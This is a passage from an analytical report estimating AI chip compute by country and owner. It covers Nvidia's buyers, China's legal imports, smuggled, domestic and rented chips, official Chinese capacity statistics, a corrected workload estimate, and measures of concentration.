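The next step is to work out who bought the chips. Nvidia's direct customers are often server makers, but it discloses that the largest cloud companies account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that half among the companies using analysts' estimates. For example, Bloomberg's analysts attributed 19% of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft. Data-centre products made up 88% of total revenue, and Microsoft presumably bought little else from Nvidia, so Microsoft accounted for just over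 21% of data-centre revenue.

Epoch AI then adjusts these shares for discounts. Hyperscalers pay 5% to 10% less than other customers, so each dollar buys them more chips. If they make up half the market and pay 90% of the full price, the average price is 95% of the full price, and they get 95/90, or about 1.06, times as many chips per dollar as the average buyer. Epoch AI also compares the shares with capital spending. If Meta had still accounted for 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, Nvidia's share of Meta's capital spending would have fallen. That is unlikely during an AI boom, so Epoch AI raised Meta's share to about 13%.

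A small part of the chip count depends on cluster data. Epoch AI takes xAI's holdings from its own estimates for the two Colossus sites, so the count isn't an independent check on those estimates. But xAI had about 550,000 H100e at the end of 2025, under 3% of the world total.

### ChinaTalk's count for China

Aqib Zakaria's count for ChinaTalk covers chips that Chinese organisations had acquired, or could use remotely, by roughly the end of 2025.

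| Source of compute | H100e | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 463,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| **Hosted in China** | **1.8 million** | |
| Rented capacity abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| **Used by Chinese organisations** | **2.8 million** | |

Legal imports are the most reliable part of the supply estimate, because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue from China. The mix of chips changed with American export rules. Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's A100 until October 2022, then the A800 and H800 until October 2023, and then the H20 until April 2025.

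| Chip | Number | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI250X | 3,000 | 600 |
| AMD MI308X | 32,500 | 22,000 |

The A100 figure is the least certain of the large ones. Nvidia sold the same chip worldwide, and Epoch AI estimates only that Chinese customers probably bought between 10% and 20% of them. The conversion for the MI308X looks wrong. Zakaria describes it as AMD's equivalent of the H20, but he counts each one as 0.66 H100e, more than four times the factor for the H20. Using the H20's factor would lower the total only slightly, by about 17,000 H100e.

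Huawei made 78% of the domestic compute, with about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 of the faster 910Cs. Nine other Chinese companies sold almost as many chips, about 1.2 million, but these are so much slower that they come to only 204,000 H100e. The largest contributors among the nine were Alibaba's chip division T-Head (70,500 H100e), Cambricon (44,000), Hygon (27,000) and Baidu's Kunlunxin (26,000). Some of the smaller companies' figures stop in mid-2025, and Zakaria left out a few firms, such as Tsingmicro and Sunrise, that publish no specifications. Both gaps make the domestic figure slightly too low for the end of the year. The figure could also be too high, because Epoch AI, which supplied the Huawei figures, assumes that Huawei sold every chip it made.

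Zakaria's hosted total of 1.8 million H100e is within the range implied by the cluster-based estimate. Correcting Pilz and colleagues' list for missing clusters gave about 950,000 H100e in China in March 2025. If capacity grew by a factor of 2.0 to 2.6 a year, that becomes 1.6 to 1.9 million by the end of 2025. However, the correction relied on IDC's national total, so the agreement supports IDC's figure rather than the list.

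Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while Zakaria's estimate implies 9% (1.8 million out of 20 million). Epoch AI's figure is lower because it excludes smuggled chips and the smaller Chinese makers. Adding Zakaria's numbers for both brings it to between 8% and 9%. This isn't strong confirmation, because Zakaria took his figures for legal imports and Huawei, which together make up 64% of his hosted total, from Epoch AI.

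### Smuggled chips

Zakaria's figure for 2024 comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). CNAS (2025) extrapolated from known cases to a median estimate of about 140,000 smuggled chips, which would have supplied about 10% of the training compute that China acquired that year. Zakaria assumed that all of them were H100s or H200s and counted 140,000 H100e. But about a third of the chips in the CNAS model were A100s, so Epoch AI calculates a lower total of 103,000 H100e.

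For 2025, Zakaria ran a Monte Carlo simulation. It picks a random value for each uncertain input from a range the analyst considers plausible, calculates the total, and repeats this many times, in this case 200,000. The median was 312,000 H100e. This was 30% higher than the earlier median of 240,000 because prosecutors had since accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting about $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware.

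In Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), Isabel Juniewicz used separate methods to estimate how many chips left legal supply chains outside China and how many passed through sellers inside China. Almost every smuggled chip goes through both stages, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

The diversion estimate starts from 12 cases in indictments and press investigations, involving about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for nearly 90% of the compute, and both are uncertain. In the Supermicro case, the indictment explicitly alleges only that $510 million of servers reached China, though other passages suggest that at least half of the $2.5 billion of servers in the case did. In the other case, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia found about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, and the remaining 50,000 may or may not be in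 China.

Juniewicz scaled these cases up in the same way that analysts correct a list of clusters for coverage. She assumed that reports are about 80% accurate and that investigators and journalists had detected about 25% of all diversion. A simplified version of the calculation is

$$\frac{282{,}000 \times 0.80}{0.25} \approx 900{,}000 \text{ H100e}$$

The actual median is about 530,000, partly because the model discounts individual cases further. For example, it counts between half and all of the Supermicro hardware and allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China.

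The detection rate is largely a guess, informed by the rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). Juniewicz considered values from 10%, which would give 2.3 million H100e in the simplified calculation, to 80%, which would give 280,000.

The resale estimate multiplies the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each sells, so it doesn't need a detection rate. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell restricted chips. Juniewicz used a range of 38 to 150 vendors for that year, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips. The middle values on a logarithmic scale are about 75 vendors and 1,600 chips each, which gives about 120,000 chips. She then assumed that 82% of smuggled chips pass through such vendors, which raises the estimate to about 145,000. The full model gives a higher figure because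 a few very large vendors raise the total. One company, Gate of the Era, reportedly sold almost $400 million of chips in about three months of 2025.

The resale method gives a median of 700,000 H100e for 2024 and 2025 together. Blending the two methods, with more weight on diversion, gives a median of 660,000 and a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The blended median is surprisingly high, since equal weights on the two methods' medians, 530,000 and 700,000, would give only 615,000. Juniewicz explains that both distributions have long upper tails, so averaging random draws from them raises the median. Averaging also narrows the interval, which is hard to justify here because several cases appear in both sets of evidence and the chips that reporters saw on sale may include Supermicro's.

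| Smuggled compute (H100e) | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 | 140,000 | 159,000 |
| 2025 | – | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| Both years | – | 452,000 | 663,000 |

Epoch AI attributes its higher 2025 figure mainly to a larger share of Blackwells, which brings its average to 1.7 H100e per chip, compared with ChinaTalk's 1.4. But more of the gap comes from its chip count, which is 30% higher (280,000 compared with 216,000).

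Replacing Zakaria's smuggling figure with Epoch AI's median raises China's hosted total from 1.8 to 2.0 million H100e. Epoch AI's full interval gives a range of 1.7 to 3.0 million. The world total stays the same in every case because Nvidia's sales already include the smuggled chips. A higher smuggling estimate only shifts chips from the official buyers' countries to China.

Those sales also make the upper end of the interval look unlikely. According to Epoch AI, about a quarter of Nvidia's compute, or roughly 3 million H100e, belongs to buyers other than the hyperscalers, xAI, CoreWeave and official Chinese customers. Epoch AI assumes that the smuggled chips came from this group. If 660,000 H100e were smuggled, that would be about a fifth of the group's total, while 1.6 million would be more than half. But the group also includes many ordinary cloud companies and large government-backed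 projects in countries such as Canada, France and the UK.

### Evidence from trade statistics

Customs records can be used to check estimates of smuggling without relying on indictments or vendors. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares the two countries' records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. If the missing $3.2 billion consisted of AI servers at the prices in the Supermicro case, this one route would have carried about 180,000 H100e, over a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate.

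In December 2026, the SemiAnalysis article *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimated that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 GW had ended up in China. If this is IT power, it would support about 1.0 million H100e with Hopper chips or 1.8 million with Blackwells. This is much larger than Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 H100e for the end of 2025, but the two don't necessarily contradict each other, because the later figure also covers most of 2026.

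The public evidence of smuggling is weaker than the article suggests. China's reported server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's reported server exports to China. But China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it sends them, so legal servers shipped through a third country create the same kind of gap. The trade category also includes ordinary servers. Prices are better evidence, because servers that reached China from Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than ordinary servers cost.

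Individual shipments are much harder to document. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, roughly 0.5% of the amount in the Supermicro case. Such records help identify routes and buyers, but adding them up would give an estimate of total smuggling close to zero.

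### Chips rented abroad

Rented capacity is the largest and least certain part of ChinaTalk's count. Zakaria set a range for each known project, ran another simulation, and applied a multiplier to account for unreported projects. The cluster that ByteDance rents from Oracle in Johor has the most influence on the result. The model also includes projects by Tencent and Alibaba in Southeast Asia, and rentals, inferred from tender documents and press reports, in American, European and other Asian data centres. Only a few sites, such as those used by the Chinese company INF Tech, have confirmed chip counts.

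The median of 1,026,000 H100e is larger than CoreWeave's whole fleet of about 781,000 at the end of 2025. A total that large is possible, since the chips are spread over many providers, but it would be about 5% of the world's AI compute. Zakaria asked the four major American cloud providers how much of their compute serves Chinese companies, and none would say.

The rental and smuggling lines can also overlap. If analysts assumed that Chinese customers rent all 136,000 chips that Megaspeed imported, and also counted the 50,000 missing chips as smuggled, they would count those 50,000 twice. An estimate of rented chips should therefore start from chips that someone has seen in a data centre rather than import records.

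At the time of Zakaria's count, American rules generally allowed Chinese companies to rent restricted chips in other countries. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a rule to close this route, which it described as bringing controls on remote access into line with those on physical shipments (BIS, 2026). According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), companies now need a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It took effect on 19 November.

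The market had already begun to react by early December. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. Zakaria's figure of a million is therefore a poor guide to what Chinese companies can rent now. A new estimate of used compute has to specify whether it is for before or after the rule, but the rule doesn't directly affect the hosted total.

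### Bringing the count forward to the end of 2026

Updating the hosted total means adding a year of Huawei's output, other Chinese chips, smuggling and any new legal imports.

Nvidia's output gives an upper bound on Huawei's, because Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. If the world's stock grew 2.6-fold from 20 million H100e, chip makers added about 32 million during the year. Even if Nvidia had made all of them, 4% would be only 1.3 million. Other companies made a large part of the 32 million. Epoch AI estimates that shipments of Google's TPUs alone reached 2 million H100e in the third quarter. Huawei's output was therefore probably under 1 million.

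The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, reached a similar result from production volumes. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, CFR used what it called very aggressive assumptions, including that Huawei would make two million chips in 2026. At 0.5 to 0.77 H100e per chip, that would be 1.0 to 1.5 million H100e. CFR put Huawei's output at about 4% of Nvidia's, and both organisations expect the percentage to fall in the following years.

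For smuggling, Nanos and colleagues identify at least $11 billion of suspicious server trade through Southeast Asia in 2026. If all of it were AI servers that ended up in China, at the prices in the Supermicro case, it would add about 620,000 H100e. This is a high estimate for that trade because some of the chips may have stayed in Southeast Asia, but it excludes other smuggling routes.

Legal imports depend on Nvidia's H200. The US government licensed H200 exports to China, but according to Epoch AI, Nvidia had not begun shipments by the end of January 2026. Every 100,000 H200s delivered since then would add 100,000 H100e, the equivalent of 670,000 H20s.

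Suppose Huawei added 1 million H100e, smugglers 620,000, and the smaller Chinese makers 200,000, about as much as in all previous years together. China's hosted total would have doubled from 1.8 to about 3.6 million, not counting any H200s. That would be 7% of a world stock of 52 million, down from 9% a year earlier. Epoch AI also found that China's share had been falling, although its figure excludes smuggled chips.

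Melito and Juniewicz estimate from customs data that about 10% of the compute added since 2022 ended up in China, which would imply over 5 million by the end of 2026. Their data may stop too early to show the latest decline. The smaller Chinese makers may also have grown faster than assumed here, or smugglers may have used routes that the trade figures miss.

### American chips at home and abroad

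For the United States, ownership is much better documented than location. The five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about 14.2 million H100e. Adding CoreWeave, xAI and the 120,000 H100e that Tesla disclosed gives about 15.7 million, or 78% of the world total. This is a minimum, because it leaves out Apple, smaller cloud companies and government laboratories.

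Some of these chips are in other countries, and foreign companies own some of the chips in the United States:

*hosted in the US = owned by US organisations − their chips abroad + foreign-owned chips in the US*

Customs data provide the most direct evidence on location. Applying Melito and Juniewicz's 72% share for the United States to the world total for the end of 2025 gives 14.4 million H100e. That is 1.3 million less than the minimum estimate of American-owned compute. If the omitted American owners had another 5% of the world's compute, the difference would be 2.3 million. Neither difference is precise, because the customs share covers a period that extends into 2026, and an error of one percentage point in either share changes the difference by 200,000 H100e.

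Data on foreign construction projects give a similar amount. If 72% of the world's compute is in the United States and 10% is in China, 18% is in other countries. Richardson and colleagues found that American companies operate 48%, by investment value, of the data-centre projects they listed outside the United States. Applying that share to the 18% of compute in other countries gives about 9% of the world total, or 1.7 million H100e. This check is rough because it treats operators as owners.

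Nvidia's accounts are of little help in working out which country its chips are in. About 20% of its revenue in the latest financial year came from customers headquartered in Taiwan, many of them presumably server makers. Nvidia estimates that 76% of its data-centre revenue from those customers was for end customers "based in the United States and Europe", but a company based in the United States can install its servers elsewhere, such as in Malaysia.

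Import records have a different weakness, since they show where a chip arrived but not whether it stayed. Nanos and colleagues believe re-exports from the United States are the largest source of restricted chips in China. Counting American imports without subtracting re-exports would attribute those chips to the United States.

The November 2026 rule may lead to better location data. According to Morrison Foerster, qualifying American companies can still receive advanced chips in the five newly restricted countries without a licence, but the exporter has to report the transaction. The US government should therefore be able to count new American-owned chips in those countries, even if it doesn't publish the count.

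These uncertainties only modestly affect the comparison with China. The United States hosted about eight times as much compute as China at the end of 2025 (14.4 million H100e against 1.8 million). Accounting for smuggling reduces that ratio to seven at Epoch AI's median estimate and to about five at the top of its interval. Zakaria estimated that Chinese organisations could use 2.8 million H100e, including what they rent abroad, and the US total is about five times that.

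## Checking the total against official statistics and workloads

The supply count gives a total of 1.8 million H100e in China at the end of 2025. Analysts can compare this total with Chinese government statistics and with estimates of the country's AI services' workloads. The official figure is close to the supply count. A mistake in the last step of the best-known workload estimate makes it appear to match even more closely.

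### China's official series

China's industry ministry publishes a total for "intelligent computing", meaning the capacity of AI chips as opposed to ordinary servers and scientific supercomputers.

| End of | EFLOPS | Change in the quarter | H100e, if dense 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 748 | – | 756,000 |
| June 2025 | 788 | 5% | 797,000 |
| September 2025 | 1,054 | 34% | 1.07 million |
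| December 2025 | 1,590 | 51% | 1.61 million |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 18% | 1.90 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 16% | 2.21 million |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 19% | 2.62 million |

The December figure comes from another agency, the National Data Administration (2026), in *数字中国发展报告(2025年)*. Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) gives the March 2026 figure. The September 2025 figure is calculated from 周 and 赵's report that capacity grew 146% in the year to September 2026 (2,592 / 2.46 = 1,054).

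The series is almost certainly in 16-bit operations. CAICT, the ministry's research institute, labels the June 2025 figure that way, as do the National Data Administration for December and ITHome's *中国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS，算力设施整体上架率达71.4%* (2026) for June 2026. The ministry didn't state the precision of the latest figure, but it would make little sense to change precision and still publish a growth rate.

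Converted at the H100's dense 16-bit rating, the official end-2025 figure is 1.61 million H100e, a little over a tenth below the supply count. Smuggled chips could explain the difference, since their owners have good reason not to report them. Without smuggled chips, the supply count falls to 1.37 million H100e, and the official figure is 18% above it.

None of these sources specifies whether the ratings are dense. Legal imports and Chinese-made chips together come to about 1,350 EFLOPS at dense ratings, or about 1,810 if owners used Nvidia's sparse ratings for the imports. The official figure of 1,590 is roughly midway between them, so the comparison doesn't show which ratings owners used.

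### How officials compile the figure

CAICT explained an early method in its *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* (2021). It took six years of chip shipments from the market research firms IDC and Gartner and multiplied each year's shipments by the average speed of the chips:

$$\text{AI compute} = \sum_{\text{last 6 years}} \text{chips shipped} \times \text{average speed per chip}$$

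CAICT assumed that servers last six years. It converted the speeds to 32-bit, excluded personal computers, phones and small devices outside data centres, and left out Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan. Its estimate for 2020 was 56 EFLOPS.

That is a supply count, so if the ministry still used it, agreement with Zakaria's estimate would show only that two sets of sales data agree. But the ministry seems to have changed methods at least twice since then. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) attributes to the ministry an implausibly low total of 90 EFLOPS for the end of 2024. That figure can't have been calculated the same way as the 56 EFLOPS for 2020, because IDC's total rose almost tenfold in those four years. Three months later, the ministry's figure was 748 EFLOPS.

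A national survey probably caused that second break. In April 2025 Shanghai's economy and informatisation commission (2025) told local companies to take part in a count of computing capacity ordered by three national agencies. The count measured capacity as of midnight on 31 March 2025, the same date as the 748 EFLOPS figure. Companies had to report each site's computing capacity, number of chips, share of Chinese-made chips, number of racks and rack occupancy.

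A survey of owners has two advantages over shipment data: it can include chips regardless of who sold them, and it can leave out chips still in a warehouse. But it depends on honest and careful answers. The Shanghai commission issued its notice on 17 April and wanted the forms back by 22 April. It warned companies that they were responsible for the accuracy of their data and could not normally change it after submission.

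The survey also covered sites that were planned or under construction, so officials could miscount existing capacity if they don't separate these sites properly. The 62 EFLOPS that CAICT quotes for Shenzhen in March 2025, for example, includes capacity under construction.

Officials have since been moving to automatic monitoring. *First 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform* (Zhu, 2025) reports that the first ten provincial-level regions connected their local systems to a national platform in August 2025. All 31 had done so by September 2026, according to He Baohong, CAICT's chief engineer. These systems still had incomplete coverage that summer. ITHome quotes Gao Wen, director of the state-backed Peng Cheng Laboratory, as saying that a unified database used by the National Data Administration covered 70% of the country's computing resources. The official total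 for June 2026 therefore probably combined automatic readings with company returns or estimates.

Provincial figures don't fit the national total well. The Jiangsu provincial government's *Jiangsu's Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026) gives the province 65.5 EFLOPS of intelligent computing at the end of 2025, which is 4% of the national figure. According to ITHome, the ten eastern provinces and cities had 55.9% of the national total in June 2026. If their share was the same six months earlier, they averaged 89 EFLOPS each, and Jiangsu was well below that average despite the claim in the title. Jiangsu's officials may have exaggerated its rank, or they may have counted fewer kinds of site than the national agencies did.

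### New chips or wider counting?

China's official total doubled in the second half of 2025, after growing only 5% in the quarter before. The increase of 802 EFLOPS is about 811,000 H100e, which is more than the country is likely to have obtained in six months.

Zakaria's figures give a rough upper limit on how much computing power was added between July and December. He estimated that smugglers brought in 312,000 H100e in 2025, and that Chinese companies had made 904,000 H100e in total by the end of that year. Even if half of each amount arrived in those six months, which is a generous assumption, especially for the Chinese chips, the total is only 608,000 H100e. Nvidia's legal sales of the H20 had stopped in April, by his account. The remaining increase of about 200,000 H100e, a quarter of the whole, would then be chips that owners had bought earlier and installed late, or chips that officials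 had previously missed.

Working backwards from the supply count leads to a similar conclusion. If China's stock grew by a factor of 2.0 to 2.6 a year, it was between 1.1 and 1.3 million H100e in mid-2025. The official figure was about 30% to 37% lower at that point, but by December the gap had shrunk to just over 10%. Either broader official counting or a rush to install stockpiled chips would produce this pattern.

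The scope may also have changed. CAICT counted 10.85 million standard racks in "computing centres" in June 2025, and the National Data Administration counted 13.73 million in "computing facilities" in December, an increase of 27%. By contrast, China Electronics News (2026) reports that the electricity use of computing facilities grew by just over 10% a year on average between 2021 and 2025, to 170 billion kilowatt-hours. Owners can install racks before they use them, but the broader term could also have added older, smaller sites to the count.

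The change of agency explains less of the steep rise, because the ministry's own figures also rise steeply, from 1,054 EFLOPS in September 2025 to 1,882 in March 2026, an average of 34% a quarter. Steady growth at that rate would give about 1,410 for December, so the National Data Administration's figure for that month may be 13% higher than the ministry's would have been.

The best evidence against a change of method is the official growth rate for June 2026. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) gives it as 177%, which matches the growth from 788 to 2,185. Statisticians who widen a count would normally revise the earlier figure before calculating growth, and the 177% is based on the unrevised figure. But the officials may simply have skipped that revision. The announcement that monitoring had become nationwide listed unclear totals and slow monitoring among the earlier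 problems.

Most of the rise was probably real, with late installation and wider counting responsible for a quarter or more. The series is safer for measuring growth from December 2025 onwards. Since then it has grown by a factor of about 1.9 a year, which new chips could plausibly explain. The ministry's 2030 target of 9,800 EFLOPS is no guide to future growth, because reaching it requires growth of only 37% a year. At the latest quarterly rate, China would reach it in about two years.

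### Counts for other countries

CAICT's 2021 white paper also estimated other countries' computing power. It put the United States at 36% of the world total in 2020, China at 31%, Europe at 11% and Japan at 6%. For AI compute alone, it put China at 52% and the United States at 19%.

The AI shares are hard to believe, because Pilz and colleagues' list of clusters, despite its gaps, never put China's share above about 40%. The discrepancy probably arises because shipment data record sales, and Google doesn't sell most of its TPUs. A method that works tolerably for China, where companies bought nearly all their AI chips from Nvidia at the time, can therefore miss a large part of the American total.

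In a smaller country, a list of individual machines can account for most of the national total, as it does in Japan. CAICT estimated that Japan had 23% of the world's supercomputing power, or about 2 EFLOPS at 32 bits. Fugaku, then the world's fastest machine, had a rated peak of 537 PFLOP/s at 64 bits, or roughly twice that at 32. Fugaku therefore accounted for about half of the national figure, and adding the next few public machines would account for nearly all of it.

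Supercomputers made up only about 8% of the roughly 26 EFLOPS that CAICT attributed to Japan, and the supercomputer Fugaku has no AI chips. A nearly complete list of AI compute would also have to include commercial clusters. An analyst could compile such a list where a dozen companies own most of the chips, by asking each company and checking the answers against imports, but this isn't feasible in China or the United States.

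### Adding up workloads

ChinaTalk's second estimate is based on workloads rather than chip counts. Nick Corvino estimated that inference for everyone who uses Chinese AI would require 237,000 H100e running continuously.

The largest part, 50,000 H100e, is for businesses that connect their own software to AI models. Corvino had no good Chinese data on this, so he started from OpenAI's. OpenAI had disclosed that about 200 organisations each used more than a trillion tokens a year, and about 9,000 used more than 10 billion. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.) Corvino took those minimums and assumed that one H100e processes 800,000 tokens an hour:

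$$\frac{200 \times 10^{12} + 9{,}000 \times 10^{10}}{8{,}760 \text{ hours} \times 800{,}000} \approx 41{,}000 \text{ H100e}$$

He added amounts for Microsoft, Anthropic, Google and companies' internal use, based on his impression of how well each was doing. He then put Chinese demand at 40% of the American total. His Chinese figure of 50,000 therefore implies an American total of 125,000, two thirds of which rests on his judgement. He thought the Chinese figure could be anywhere from 20,000 to 70,000.

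Corvino estimated that casual users need only about 1,000 H100e, assuming 300 million people who each use 1,000 tokens a day. At 800,000 tokens an hour per H100e, they would need almost 16,000, so he must have assumed much smaller models for these users. That is reasonable for quick translations and photo filters, and using the higher figure would raise the inference total by only 6%.

Two of the other categories, which together make up 32% of the inference total, are much more uncertain. Corvino allowed 30,000 H100e for recommending videos and products on apps such as Douyin and Taobao, though he noted that much of this work runs on specialised or smaller chips. He allowed another 45,000 for surveillance, military and industrial uses, the figure he trusted least. China has 600 to 700 million surveillance cameras, and nobody outside the government knows how much of their video goes through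 data centres.

Corvino then converted running chips to installed chips. He assumed that 55% of installed inference chips are serving requests at any moment, because demand falls at night and operators keep spare capacity for busy periods. Dividing 237,000 by 0.55 gives 431,000 installed inference chips. Adding the 128,000 H100e for training brings the minimum needed for all this work to 558,000.

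Finally, he divided by 20% to allow for chips in transit, in reserve, between training runs or not yet fully online. The result was 2.8 million H100e.

### Idle chips counted twice

The last step is wrong. Corvino defines the 20% as the share of all chips China has ever bought that are active at a given moment, so he should have divided the number of active chips by 20%. He instead divided 558,000, which already includes inference chips waiting for requests and training chips between runs.

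For inference, the number of working chips is 237,000. For training, it is the year's 298 million H100e-hours spread over 8,760 hours, or about 34,000. The corrected total is

$$\frac{237{,}000 + 34{,}000}{0.20} \approx 1.4 \text{ million H100e}$$

This is half of the published figure. If 271,000 out of a total of 2.8 million H100e are working, that is just under 10% of the chips, slightly below Corvino's own range of 10% to 30%.

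| Share of all chips working | Corvino's calculation | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6 million | 2.7 million |
| 20% | 2.8 million | 1.4 million |
| 30% | 1.9 million | 900,000 |

Dividing 558,000 by 20% would be correct if 20% were the share of purchased chips in service, but it is implausible that the other 80% are out of service. A delay of one quarter between sale and installation accounts for only about 20% of the purchased chips. Even if another 30% were unused in badly run local data centres, the total would be only about 1.1 million.

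Even with the arithmetic corrected, the estimate is imprecise because it depends on a utilisation rate that Corvino took from conversations and a loose consensus. He says more research is needed. He calculated that each percentage point changes his total by 186,000 H100e, which is an average over the whole range. In his version, lowering the rate from 20% to 19% adds about 150,000 H100e, while lowering it from 11% to 10% adds about 500,000.

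The units don't match either. Corvino's 237,000 is the number of H100s that could do the inference work, whereas the supply count rates chips by arithmetic speed, which understates an H20's inference performance. China's H20s might therefore handle much of the inference load while adding little to the supply count. If so, a workload estimate overstates the rated capacity the country needs.

Corvino also projected his total to the end of 2026. If inference demand grew fivefold, as he says global token use does each year, China would need about 11 million H100e. The official count for September 2026 was 2.6 million, and adding all of Zakaria's foreign capacity brings it to only 3.6 million. Either demand grew more slowly, or operators got more tokens from each chip and left fewer chips idle, so a workload estimate can't safely hold those rates constant for a year.

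### What the 71.4% measures

In July 2026 Xinhua's English service reported that China's computing facilities had an "overall utilization rate" of 71.4%. Using this official rate in place of Corvino's 20% would reduce the corrected total from 1.4 million to 380,000 H100e.

The Chinese report, Xinhua's *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (2026), uses the term 上架率, which means rack occupancy, the share of rack space filled with equipment. Reading it as the share of computing capacity in use would be a mistake caused by translation. A full rack can be idle all day. The rate also covers all kinds of computing facilities, including those with only ordinary servers. It is useful for estimating how much equipment a building contains, as Epoch AI did with a similar rate at Horinger, but not how heavily that equipment is used.

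The word "utilisation" can refer to at least four different rates:

| Rate | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 71.4% | Rack space with equipment in it (the ministry) |
| 55% | Deployed inference chips serving requests at a given moment (Corvino) |
| 20% | All purchased chips doing any work at a given moment (Corvino) |
| 40–50% | Rated arithmetic speed achieved in a well-run training job (CAICT) |

CAICT doesn't give a national usage rate for chips. It reports only that usage varies widely between facilities and that centres led by local governments or state investors have the most room for improvement. Some of its examples have high usage, such as a centre in Ningbo with a reported rate above 80%, but these are success stories and can't be used to estimate the national rate.

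### How much the agreement proves

Zakaria and Corvino did not share their numbers until both had finished, so neither adjusted his estimate to match the other's. Their agreement is still weak evidence, because Corvino's range for the utilisation rate allowed any total from 1.9 to 5.6 million. If the total were equally likely to fall anywhere in that range on a logarithmic scale, it would land within 5% of Zakaria's by chance about one time in eleven. Corvino acknowledged that both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out. The two estimates differ by a factor of two once the last step is corrected.

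The two estimates agree if about 10% of the chips are busy, so the difference between them doesn't show that Zakaria's count is too high. The workload estimate is more useful for judging roughly what share of the chips are busy, taking the supply count as the number of chips. That share is between 6% and 15% across Zakaria's range of 1.8 to 4.8 million chips.

Such low shares are hard to reconcile with the million H100e that Zakaria thinks Chinese companies can use abroad. Customers pay for rented chips whether or not they use them. At the $1.95 an hour that Epoch AI estimated for Anthropic, renting a million H100e for a year would cost about $17.1 billion, more than OpenAI spent on cloud computing in 2025. Customers are unlikely to pay that and leave nine tenths of the chips idle. If 55% of the chips were in use, they alone would do twice the work that Corvino found in all of China's AI.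 Corvino probably missed a lot of work, and Zakaria's rental figure is probably too high.

The match between the supply count and the official statistics is better evidence. If the ministry's figure does come from a survey of owners, it is based mainly on a different source from Zakaria's count, which uses sellers' accounts and production estimates. The official figure could also easily have been half or twice the supply count.

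The survey probably misses smuggled chips, and the supply count leaves out many slower ones, so these omissions may still have brought the two totals closer together. According to IDC figures quoted by CAICT, China bought more than 2.7 million AI accelerators in 2024, of which about 820,000 were Chinese. The remaining almost 1.9 million foreign accelerators, bought in a single year, are nearly as many as Zakaria counted as legal imports since the A100 went on sale. IDC must therefore be including large numbers of small, cheap cards, and companies may have reported such cards in the survey too.

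In the rough projection from chip supply, China's hosted total doubles during 2026, which would put it at about 3.0 million H100e in September. The official figure for that month is 2.6 million, which is 14% lower. The gap was about the same at the end of 2025.

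## How the compute is divided among organisations

The same national total could belong mostly to one company or be spread over a thousand. To estimate how it is divided, an analyst assigns each cluster, or each chip in the supply count, to an organisation. The result depends on whether the analyst chooses the owner, the operator or the user, which are often three different companies.

### Owner, operator and user

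The "owner" column in Epoch AI's older cluster dataset sometimes gives the owner of the building. For example, it lists Applied Digital, a data-centre developer, as the owner of planned clusters in Ellendale, North Dakota, but Applied Digital was going to lease the buildings there to the cloud company CoreWeave. A table of operators would list the site under Applied Digital, because it runs the buildings. A table of chip owners would list it under CoreWeave, assuming CoreWeave installs its own chips, and a table of users would list it under CoreWeave's customers.

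The table of operators is the most useful for inspecting or regulating data centres. The table of owners shows who can sell or rent out the chips, and the table of users shows who can train and run models. An analyst has to apply the same definition (operator, owner or user) to every entry, consistently either combine subsidiaries with their parent companies or list them separately, and keep a row for compute whose holder is unknown.

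### Measuring concentration

The simplest measure of concentration is the largest holder's share of the total. It doesn't depend on how the rest is divided, so a country where the top two companies have 30% and 29% gets the same score as one where they have 30% and 2%.

The effective number of holders takes account of every share. If the holders' shares are *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, it is

$$N = \frac{1}{s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \dots}$$

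Four holders with 25% each give an effective number of 4. If one of the four has nearly everything, the number falls towards 1. Here is the calculation for two invented countries with the same total:

| | Concentrated country | Scattered country |
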